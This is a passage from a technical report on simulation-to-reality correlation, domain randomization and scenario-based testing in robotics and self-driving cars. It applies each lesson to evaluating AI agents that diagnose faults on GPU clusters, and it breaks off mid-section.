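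*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) located the problem more directly by testing simulated physics and simulated images separately. When a robot controller received real camera images but the arm moved according to simulated physics, the controller's performance did not drop. When it received simulated images and the real arm responded, performance fell by about 25% over three tasks. The simulated images were therefore the main problem, at least for the one controller tested. Developers of a simulated cluster could similarly combine real logs with simulated responses to commands, and then simulated logs with real responses.

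### Recent tests of general-purpose robot models

Most recent paired tests concern vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, on the same five models. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks across simulation and a real robot arm, then changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle. In all, they ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

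The table shows averages over these changes. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, so it is 1 when the order in simulation exactly matches the order in reality.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson (SRCC) | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after light fine-tuning | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

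The averages combine very different results across conditions. VLA-Arena ranked all five models correctly when the instructions changed, but when the appearance changed, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of exactly zero with the real one. SIMPLER could not test changes of object, so its average covers only three conditions. REALM's advantage over VLA-Arena does not extend to picking the model that performs best in reality, which each did in three of four conditions.

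For the last row, the models practiced briefly in the simulator before being tested there. This was meant to get them used to how the simulator looks and behaves, and some scored lower on some tasks afterwards. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator reproduced the models' real weaknesses less accurately than with no practice, perhaps because the models had memorized the simulated tasks. The researchers chose the amount of practice by comparing simulated results with the same real results, so 0.875 may be slightly optimistic for the same reason as Habitat's 0.844.

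PolaRiS, which turns a short video of a real scene into a simulated one, also relies on models practicing in simulation first. Jain and colleagues tested it in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per model in each. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Before these tests, the models trained on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank them accurately. An AI agent might similarly do badly on a simulated cluster because of an unfamiliar command format that the real cluster doesn't use. Some practice could remove this handicap, but too much could teach the agent the simulator's quirks.

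The highest correlation comes from a simulator with no explicit physics. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. A robot model acts on these generated images, and a vision-language model grades the resulting video from 0 to 5. Over eight robot models and 4,186 videos, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large programme of real-world tests. The evaluation took 100 GPU-hours. When the grader could only pass or fail each video, with no partial credit, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

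### Why the correlations differ so much

The two simulations in the study by Silwal and colleagues show that matching matters. Visual fidelity also matters for robots that depend on cameras. Dropping 5% of the triangles from the scanned surfaces in Kadian's laboratory reduced the SRCC by 23%. *A Practical Recipe* concludes that the simulator's overall fidelity matters more than matching objects exactly, because replacing a simulated banana with five other foods left the ranking of the models unchanged. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, since the test covered one task in one simulator and did not vary the fidelity.

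The spread of ability among the models probably explains much of the rest. Jain and colleagues also tested their models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. Scores this close together cannot predict real performance well, and Habitat's original success scores had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, included controllers from early in training, some of them very weak, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

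RoboWorld's result of 0.989 may also owe a lot to the spread in ability among the models it ranked. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels and other places where nobody had tested the robots. The scores from these invented places still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. RoboWorld may work almost anywhere, or the eight models may differ so much in general ability that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. If the second explanation is right, the 0.989 is little evidence that RoboWorld could separate two similar models or predict how one would do in a particular kitchen.

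### How much a high correlation supports

Most of these correlations are based on very few systems. The standard Fisher transformation gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r among n systems by applying tanh to both ends of artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3). It treats the systems as a random sample from a larger population with roughly normal scores.

| Case | Systems | Correlation | 95% interval |
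|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat success, original settings | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Habitat success, tuned settings | 9 | 0.844 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Any study with five systems | 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| Any study with eight systems | 8 | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

With five systems, a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with almost no relationship. It would take about 30 systems to raise the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to 0.8. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models are related (three of the five in *A Practical Recipe* belong to one family) and related models provide less information than unrelated ones. Rankings are just as uncertain. A random ranking of five models would have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with the true order about 12% of the time.

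The real scores are noisy too. *A Practical Recipe* uses five real runs for each model, task and change, or about 45 per model for each kind of change. With 45 runs and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points, so some of the simulation's apparent ranking errors may come from noise in the real scores.

Even if the correlation were known to be exactly 0.9, it would be hard to tell from simulation which of two similar agents is better. If the agents' real success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best straight-line predictions from their simulated scores would still have errors with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

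Simulated scores can also be far from real ones, even when the SRCC is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A company that required a simulated score of 80% could then accept an agent that fails in 40% of real incidents.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some controllers' simulated success rates rose and fell with the real ones during training but at a different level. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes a video simulator from Google that tracked how well robot models coped with different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest model, but underestimated how often they succeeded. The survey also reports a case in which the absolute errors were more informative than the correlation. Careful reconstruction of a two-armed robot's workspace cut the average error in the simulated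 scores from 17.5 points to 7.0. The correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.90, but with only ten combinations of task and controller, that increase could be chance.

A high correlation is therefore decent evidence that the simulator can rank agents that resemble those in the paired test and differ from one another about as much as those did. Certifying an agent also requires real runs, which methods such as SureSim combine with simulated runs.

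### Failing in the same ways

*A Practical Recipe* also asks whether a simulator reveals the weaknesses that a model has in reality. For each model, the researchers took its success rate S under each kind of change and computed

I = (S_best − S) / (S_best − S_worst)

where S_best and S_worst are the model's highest and lowest success rates over all the changes. I is 0 for the least harmful change and 1 for the most harmful. The averages over the five models were:

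| | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by changes of layout, and REALM reproduced this order. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout first and paid too little attention to unfamiliar objects. REALM also had the best model ranking, and the researchers conclude that a reliable simulator should make models fail as they do in reality. This is plausible, but the link between matching real failures and ranking models well rests on three simulators, one of which lacks a category.

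The formula also removes the size of the effects. A model with success rates of 90%, 89%, 88% and 87% under the four changes gets the same values of I as one with 90%, 60%, 30% and 0%. A simulator could therefore show the right pattern of weaknesses but make them all look trivial. Reports need to include the raw success rates alongside I.

Failure patterns can expose problems that an overall score hides. An agent might solve 80% of link faults and 20% of storage faults on a simulated cluster, but 20% of link faults and 80% of storage faults on the real one. If both kinds were equally common, it would score 50% on both clusters and have no performance gap, but the simulator would mislead operators about which faults the agent solves well.

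### What a comparable cluster study would measure

A cluster version of these experiments would run the same agents, with the same tools and time limits, on matched incidents in the simulator and on the real cluster. Engineers would inject a fault into the real cluster, record the state of the job, and reproduce both in the simulator. Ideally, the experiment would include well over eight agents built on several models, with some weak agents and a few that perform about equally well.

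The study would report SRCC and MMRV with confidence intervals. It would also report success rates overall and for each type of fault, so that readers could check the absolute gaps and the failure patterns. It should also compare what the agents did, such as which machine they blamed and how many restarts they used, because two runs can both succeed even though the agent found the fault in one and kept restarting until the problem went away in the other. If the developers adjust the simulator to match the real results, they should set aside some agents and some types of fault beforehand and report how well the simulator predicts the real results for those.

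Real and simulated runs should take place over the same period, and the real runs of different agents should alternate. Li and colleagues cite a robot controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 real trials, but in none of 8 from the same starting positions after somebody reorganized the laboratory. A cluster changes at least as much when its operators update software or replace parts, and researchers who tested one agent in March and another in June could mistake such a change for a difference between the agents.

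The main obstacle is cost. Kadian and colleagues needed 405 real runs of six minutes each to test nine models. At the H100 prices and the 3.3-hour incidents described earlier, 405 incidents on 512 GPUs would cost roughly $1.9 million to $2.4 million. On 64 GPUs, they would cost about $230,000 to $300,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the study would not cover faults that appear only at larger scale.

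## Domain randomization and its limits

Paired tests measure how much a simulator's errors matter. Roboticists also try to make those errors matter less, most often through domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters widely so that a system does not depend on any one setting. If the simulated versions differ enough, reality may fall within the range the robot has learned to handle.

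### How the method works

A developer chooses which parameters to vary, such as the weight of an object or the friction of a table, and sets a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the program draws new values from these ranges, which in effect creates a new simulator. The robot practises in it for one episode, and then the program draws again. Training searches for the policy with the best average result:

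π* = arg max E[ J(π, μ) ], with μ drawn from ρ

Here μ is the list of parameter values, ρ is the distribution set by the ranges, and J(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those values. The policy does not receive μ as an input.

System identification instead tries to find the real values. Developers carry out the same actions on the real robot and in the simulator, and adjust μ until the two respond alike:

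μ̂ = arg min Σ ‖s_sim(t; μ) − s_real(t)‖²

The sum runs over the time steps t of the recording. This requires real data, which may not be enough to determine the answer. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where strong resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough table or both.

A third approach is adaptation during use, in which the robot infers the conditions from the results of its first actions. A separate module can estimate μ and pass it to the policy, or a policy with memory can learn to do this itself. Domain randomization encourages the second kind of adaptation, because a policy that detects early that an object is heavy and adjusts will do better on average than one that handles every object the same way.

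Developers often combine these approaches. The racing drones mentioned earlier, for example, relied on both system identification and randomization.

### Finding objects and pushing a puck

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only crude computer-generated images for training. Each training image showed surfaces with random colours and patterns, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten other objects. On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm guided by two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

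The benefit depended on what the researchers varied. Accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. Training on images with no objects besides the target raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but barely changed it when the target was alone. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its default), the friction of the puck and the time between actions. A policy with memory succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and in 25 of 28 real ones. It did equally well after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of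 the puck.

Policies without memory did worse. The one trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials, and the one trained without it failed all 10 of its trials. The researchers did not test a policy with memory but no randomization, so the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

Policies with memory succeeded less often when one kind of variation was removed from their training. Without observation noise, the success rate fell from 89% to 25%. With a fixed time between actions, it fell to 29%, even though the variation had added only 1 to 8 milliseconds on average to a 40-millisecond step. These tests had 12 and 17 trials, but the drops are too large to be chance. A developer could easily have dismissed such small timing differences as unimportant.

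### The robot hand

OpenAI then tried a much harder problem, controlling a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or completed 50 rotations.

The researchers first measured the real hand and centred many of the randomization ranges on those measurements. For example, they varied friction by up to 30% in either direction and masses by up to 50%. They also added simple models of effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and tracking markers that briefly disappear. To see which additions mattered, they trained policies without some of them and ran each policy ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand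 changed.

| Training simulator | Mean real rotations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All variation and added effects | 18.8 | 13 |
| Without observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Without varied physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| Without the added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| Without any of these | 1.1 | 0 |

Varying the physics and adding the missing effects were both essential. Even the best policy did far worse in the real world than in simulation, where its median was 50. The variation also increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same level of performance, from 3 years in the basic simulator to about 100 years.

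Choosing the ranges by hand took months of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, usually one measured on the real robot.
2. The program picks a parameter, sets it to the top or bottom of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy.
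3. After enough tests at that boundary, the program moves it outward if the average result is above an upper threshold, and inward if it is below a lower one.
4. Training continues on simulators drawn from the updated ranges.

By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although real gravity is always about 9.8. This variation was meant to force the policy to adapt. In simulation, the hand took about 1.6 seconds longer for its first turn of the whole cube than for later ones, and it slowed again when the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through.

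They first compared seven policies on the block task, with 500 simulated and 10 real trials each. The simulated trials all used ranges similar to those chosen by hand in 2018.

| Policy | Mean rotations, simulated | Mean rotations, real |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
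| Automatic ranges, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, very large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic ranges, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained with wider ranges did better on the real hand, but they had also trained for longer. The fairest comparison is between the manual ranges and the large automatic ones, because both policies trained for nearly 14 days with the same settings. The policy with automatic ranges did much better on the real hand, but nobody had adjusted the manual ranges for changes to the hardware, so the experiment does not show that automatic ranges beat well-chosen manual ones.

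For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand carried them out. The best policy completed a scramble of 26 face rotations in two of ten trials. It got at least halfway in six, which is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 rotations. In these trials, sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to rely on cameras for the angles too, it got halfway twice and never finished. The best policy had trained for months, and policies trained for two weeks never got halfway.

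### When it works in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that the method can work without any real training data, under certain conditions. They measure how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real system, which differs from the performance gap defined earlier. The conditions are roughly these:

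- The real system behaves like one of the simulators in the set.
- The agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected number of steps, D.
- The policy has memory.
- If the parameters vary continuously, there is a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, and small differences between simulators near reality change the policy's results only slightly.

With M possible simulators and H steps, the shortfall is then at most on the order of D√(M³H log(MH)). This bound grows more slowly than H, so the average shortfall per step shrinks over a long task.

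The bound in the proof depends on the number of simulators, M. Suppose some policy falls short of the best possible result by at most C in every simulator. The policy with the best average result across the simulators then has an average shortfall of at most C, so its shortfalls add up to at most M·C. Since no shortfall can be negative, its shortfall in the one simulator that matches reality is also at most M·C. If C is 2 percentage points, the bound is 20 points with 10 simulators. With 100 simulators it is 200 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

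For continuous parameters, the chance of drawing a simulator close to reality replaces 1/M. Doubling the ranges of five independent parameters makes that chance 32 times smaller, if the original ranges already included reality. This is a worst case, and the robot hand did well with very wide ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) argues that uniform ranges have such weak guarantees partly because they ignore data already recorded from the real system. It studies an alternative that fits the parameter distribution to that data before training, while keeping some variation.

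An AI agent that keeps earlier commands and outputs in its context has a memory, so it could meet that condition on a cluster. The condition that the agent can reach any state from any other is harder to meet, because an agent that deletes the only good checkpoint cannot get it back. Chen and colleagues show that the method can fail almost completely without this condition.

### How it fails

The randomized ranges may not include the real values. When Akkaya and colleagues retested the 2018 policy, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand. A software update could cause the same problem on a cluster. For example, Lablup's storage fix shortened startup so much that a range centred on the old time could easily exclude the new one.

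Ranges that are too wide can make an agent overcautious. Suppose an agent suspects a machine is faulty and is right 80% of the time. It can remove the machine at once, or first run a 15-minute test that is always right. A wrong removal causes one extra restart. If a restart takes 33 minutes, the average loading time on Lablup's cluster, acting at once loses 6.6 minutes on average, which is less than the test takes. But if restarts in training take anywhere from 10 minutes to 5 hours, acting at once loses 31 minutes on average. An agent that cannot tell how long restarts take will learn to test every time, and will waste about 8 minutes per incident on the real cluster. An agent that looks up past restart times in the logs can avoid this.

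The robot experiments show that wide ranges slow down training, but they do not show this kind of harm on real hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges, training took longer with wider ranges. They suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn this way.

Randomization's most serious limit, which calibration shares, is that it cannot add a mechanism the simulator lacks. In the 2018 experiments, an object's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole in the real hand, but the simulated hand had no screw holes. The simulated motor slack and delays helped because somebody knew about these effects and wrote them into the simulator.

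Developers can partly prepare for unknown effects by adding generic disturbances. OpenAI applied small random forces to the block, and a cluster simulator could make commands fail or time out at random. Those failures might teach an agent to check whether its commands worked, but they would not teach it what an overloaded storage system looks like.

Recent surveys treat randomization as a partial solution. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) still calls the sim-to-real gap inevitable and says it degrades real-world performance. Aljalbout and colleagues credit randomization with some of the field's most impressive results, including four-legged walking robots, but the procedure they recommend starts by making the simulator more accurate and ends by testing on the real system, adjusting the simulator and training again.

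### Training on varied clusters and testing on them

Training an AI agent on many different simulated clusters may make it more robust, for the same reasons as with robots. Developers do not need to know exactly what the real cluster is like, and they can judge the result by running the agent on it. The main drawback is that the agent needs more practice. If it needed 33 times as many episodes, as the robot hand did, training would be practical with a computed model but probably not with a live system.

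Varying the test clusters serves a different purpose. It can show that an agent's good score depends on one configuration. If an agent solves 90% of incidents in the default configuration, 88% when metrics arrive late and 40% when the log format changes, it is relying on the default log format. Developers of self-driving cars vary test scenarios for similar reasons, and SREGym has tested agents with added noise.

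If an agent succeeds in all of 30 randomly drawn cluster configurations, its failure rate over the chosen ranges is probably below 10%. That estimate does not apply to clusters outside those ranges, and a good score does not show that any real cluster falls within them.

The average score also depends on the ranges. An agent that solves 90% of incidents when metrics are less than a minute late, and 50% when they are later, would average 70% if delays ranged uniformly from zero to two minutes, and 54% if they ranged up to ten. Neither average describes a real cluster unless its delays follow the same distribution. Reporting the success rate at each delay would be more useful, because operators could look up the rates for the delays they see on their own cluster.

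Testers should also avoid testing an agent on the same randomization ranges it trained on. In OpenAI's block experiment, the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges came third of seven in simulation but sixth on the real hand. The simulated test closely resembled that policy's training, which probably inflated its score. Across all seven policies, the correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.69.

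Testing without any variation can be even more misleading. Akkaya and colleagues trained two versions of the network that tracked the cube, one with randomization and one without. In simulation, the version trained without randomization estimated the cube's orientation more accurately, with an error of 4.0° against 6.5°. On real images, its error was 129°, compared with 7.8° for the version trained with randomization.

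### Varying the 512-GPU incident

In the running example, one degraded network link stalls a job on 64 machines. A developer could vary at least these factors:

| Factor | What to vary | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Number of machines, how the network connects them, which link is bad | An agent that expects the fault in a familiar place |
| Metric delay | Seconds to minutes, with some readings missing | An agent that blames whichever machine reports a problem first |
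| Background faults | None to several, including harmless alerts and a second slow link | An agent that stops at the first anomaly |
| Software versions | Driver, communication library and scheduler | An agent that uses commands found in only one version |
| Log formats | Wording, timestamps, machine names, order of fields | An agent that searches for a memorized phrase |

Changing one factor at a time shows which one the agent depends on, and changing several together can reveal combinations that cause problems. Five factors with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, so a test would normally sample them. Some factors depend on others and can't be sampled independently. For example, log formats depend on software versions, so drawing the two separately would produce clusters that could not exist.

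This variation would not fix a simulator that lacks the mechanisms behind the incident. For example, if the simulator generates each GPU's timings separately, adding noise will not make healthy GPUs wait for slow ones, so the agent will never have to tell the slow GPUs from the ones waiting for them. Variation also won't produce overloaded shared storage or half-finished commands if the simulator doesn't model them.

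Domain randomization also won't expose an agent that restarts the machines one after another, because that approach works with any topology, log format or software version. Even varying the restart time won't expose it if the grader ignores recovery time.

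## Self-driving cars in simulation, on test tracks and on roads

Most of the robot studies asked whether a simulator could train a robot or rank several. Developers of self-driving cars also have to certify that a car is safe enough for public roads. The failures that matter most for that decision are too rare to measure in advance, so developers combine simulation, track tests and road driving.

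### Why road miles are not enough

In 2013, US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report by the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they do no worse. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough failure-free miles to bring this chance down to 1 − C:

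n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

For small F and 95% confidence, n is about 3/F. At the human fatality rate, this is 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. A single death would increase the number of miles required. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require driving until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

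A test can easily miss a dangerous car if it is too short. A car that has an accident on average once in N trips has about a 37% chance of completing N trips without one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves a general version of this result, showing that a test of that length will often fail to tell such a car from one that never has accidents.

Developers also change a car's software after the test miles are driven. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. That is strictly true, but most updates probably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, and a developer who knows this has some reason to count the old miles, though it is hard to say how much. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a statistical method that avoids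 optimistic assumptions about a car's safety before testing. In its example, a fleet has 43 fatalities, the number expected over about 5 billion miles at a rate 20% below the human one. The method then requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods to support that rate.

Measuring the rate of more common events takes far fewer miles. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, counted more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and its next analysis counted over 270 million through June. That analysis reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. This implies that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 such crashes, enough to estimate their rate to within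 about 14%.

For deaths, however, the fleet's 270 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require, even if nobody had died. The comparison is also imperfect, because the death rate they use covers all US roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that runs a cluster. To show with 95% confidence that the agent deletes the only good checkpoint in fewer than one in 1,000 incidents, a developer would need to run about 3,000 incidents without a deletion. At the earlier estimate of $4,600 to $6,000 in machine time per 512-GPU incident, the test would cost about $14 million to $18 million. The developer might have to repeat it after changing the agent's underlying model.

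### From a description to a test case

Most miles are uneventful, so developers try to test dangerous situations directly. They keep a scenario library, a structured collection of test situations, each with parameters they can vary. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of detail for describing scenarios, which the German research project PEGASUS helped to establish.

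For example, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car that turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses in front of it and hesitates partway. The last two pedestrian entries in this table come from their paper, and the cluster entries are imaginary.

| Level | Pedestrian crossing | Stalled training job |
|---|---|---|
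| Functional: a description in ordinary language | A car turns right while a pedestrian crosses and hesitates | One bad network link stalls a job |
| Abstract: the same situation as formal constraints that a program can read | The pedestrian's path crosses the car's path; the pedestrian walks, stops, then walks on | Exactly one link slows after training starts; no process crashes |
| Logical: parameters with ranges | Start after 7–15 s; walk 4–7 m; hesitate 1–3 s | Link at 1–50% of normal speed; metrics 0–10 minutes late |
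| Concrete: one value for each parameter | Start after 10.54 s; walk 4.50 m; hesitate 2.67 s | Link of machine 37 at 12%; metrics 90 seconds late |

Only concrete scenarios can run. A program can generate them from a logical scenario by trying every combination of values on a grid, drawing values at random, or searching for failures. A search needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing. Fremont and colleagues required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre at all times, so the score was the smallest distance between the two centres during the run, minus 2.5 metres. A run that scores 0.1 is safe, but a search algorithm would try scenarios similar to it before scenarios similar to one that scores 6.

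Getting from an abstract scenario to concrete ones is harder, because a program has to generate movements that satisfy all the constraints. ROADLOGIC, an open-source system by Bartocci and colleagues, does this in stages and produces valid simulations within minutes. A logic solver first finds a rough sequence of manoeuvres, such as "drive behind, change lane, pass". A motion planner then turns the sequence into trajectories that a car could physically follow, and a monitor checks the finished simulation against the original description. This check is needed because the planner may, for example, brake to avoid a collision and never complete the overtaking manoeuvre that the test was supposed to contain. A similar check would be useful on a simulated cluster, where an injected fault may fail to take effect, and an agent that does nothing would then appear to have solved the incident.

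### From the simulator to the track

Fremont and colleagues tested their pedestrian scenario on a real test track, GoMentum Station in California. They first drove around one of its urban areas to collect laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, then used them to build a digital twin, a simulated copy that included bumps and cracks in the road. The simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln sedan, both ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

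The researchers sampled 1,294 concrete scenarios from the ranges in the table and simulated each. About 2% broke the 2.5-metre rule. They plotted the results and picked seven scenarios to run on the track. Two had failed in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning they had passed with parameters close to those of failing cases. The last two were safe and had only safe cases around them.

On the track, a pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. It took eight people half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. They completed 23 runs of the seven cases:

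| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

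Of the eight runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe on the track (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had been safe or marginal in simulation, 14 were safe on the track (93.3%). If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming independent runs. The percentages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to nearly 100% for the second.

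The simulator was useful for finding failures. If its 2% failure rate was about right, a team picking seven cases at random would have had an 87% chance of picking no failing case. When the team used the simulator to choose cases, the car hit the dummy in the first run of the first case.

It is much harder to conclude that a case is safe because it passed in simulation. If the percentages held for the whole scenario, the 2% of cases that fail in simulation would be unsafe on the track 62.5% of the time, which is 1.25% of all runs. The 98% that pass would be unsafe 6.7% of the time, or about 6.5% of all runs. More than four-fifths of the unsafe runs would therefore come from cases that passed in simulation. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers chose marginal cases for being close to failures, and the only unsafe run among the 15 runs of passing cases came from one of them.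 But they made only five runs of the clearly safe cases, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

The size of the simulated margin didn't help much to predict which marginal cases would go wrong either. The one that did had a larger simulated distance than one of the two safe cases.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from the test equipment. The machine that pulled the dummy could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this effect, the researchers entered the actual timings from four track runs with good position data into the simulator and ran each simulation five times.

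The simulated and real trajectories still differed. On a measure of largest deviation that combines metres and seconds, the real run was 5 to 11 units from its simulations, while repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 units from one another. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight slope. The simulated car also could not start in exactly the right place, because Apollo would not drive from there. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator produced qualitatively similar runs but was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

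The simulator was deterministic, so the variation among repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A single simulated run of each case can therefore be misleading. An AI agent built on a language model also usually varies from run to run, so a tester should repeat each simulated incident and report how often the agent succeeds.

The researchers also examined why the real car failed. In driving systems such as Apollo, a perception module detects objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*). In the collision, perception stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, the system predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, planning kept switching between letting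 the pedestrian pass and going first. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so a case that was unsafe both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons in each.

### From scenario results to a real failure rate

A company that has run thousands of scenarios still has to decide when to stop testing and work out how much risk remains. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that current practice doesn't provide a way to do either.

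It is impossible to test a self-driving car in every possible situation. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a calculation that gave 10³¹ possible test cases for one example set of scenarios. A reduction method still left 120 million, which would take about 13,000 years at the track team's pace of 25 runs a day.

Developers therefore often stop testing when they reach a target for coverage, the share of possible situations they have tested. For continuous parameters, this share depends on how they divide the ranges. Dividing each of the three pedestrian parameters into 10 intervals gives 1,000 combinations, and 1,294 random cases will cover about 73% of them. With 20 intervals there are 8,000 combinations, and the same cases cover about 15%. Even full coverage does not measure how often the car will fail, because it counts all situations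 equally, however common or dangerous they are.

Zhao and colleagues propose to estimate the probability of failure per scenario, θ, for scenarios drawn at the frequencies with which they occur in real driving:

θ = Σ θᵢ · pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of real driving that belongs to logical scenario i, and θᵢ is the probability of failure within it. The following numbers are imaginary:

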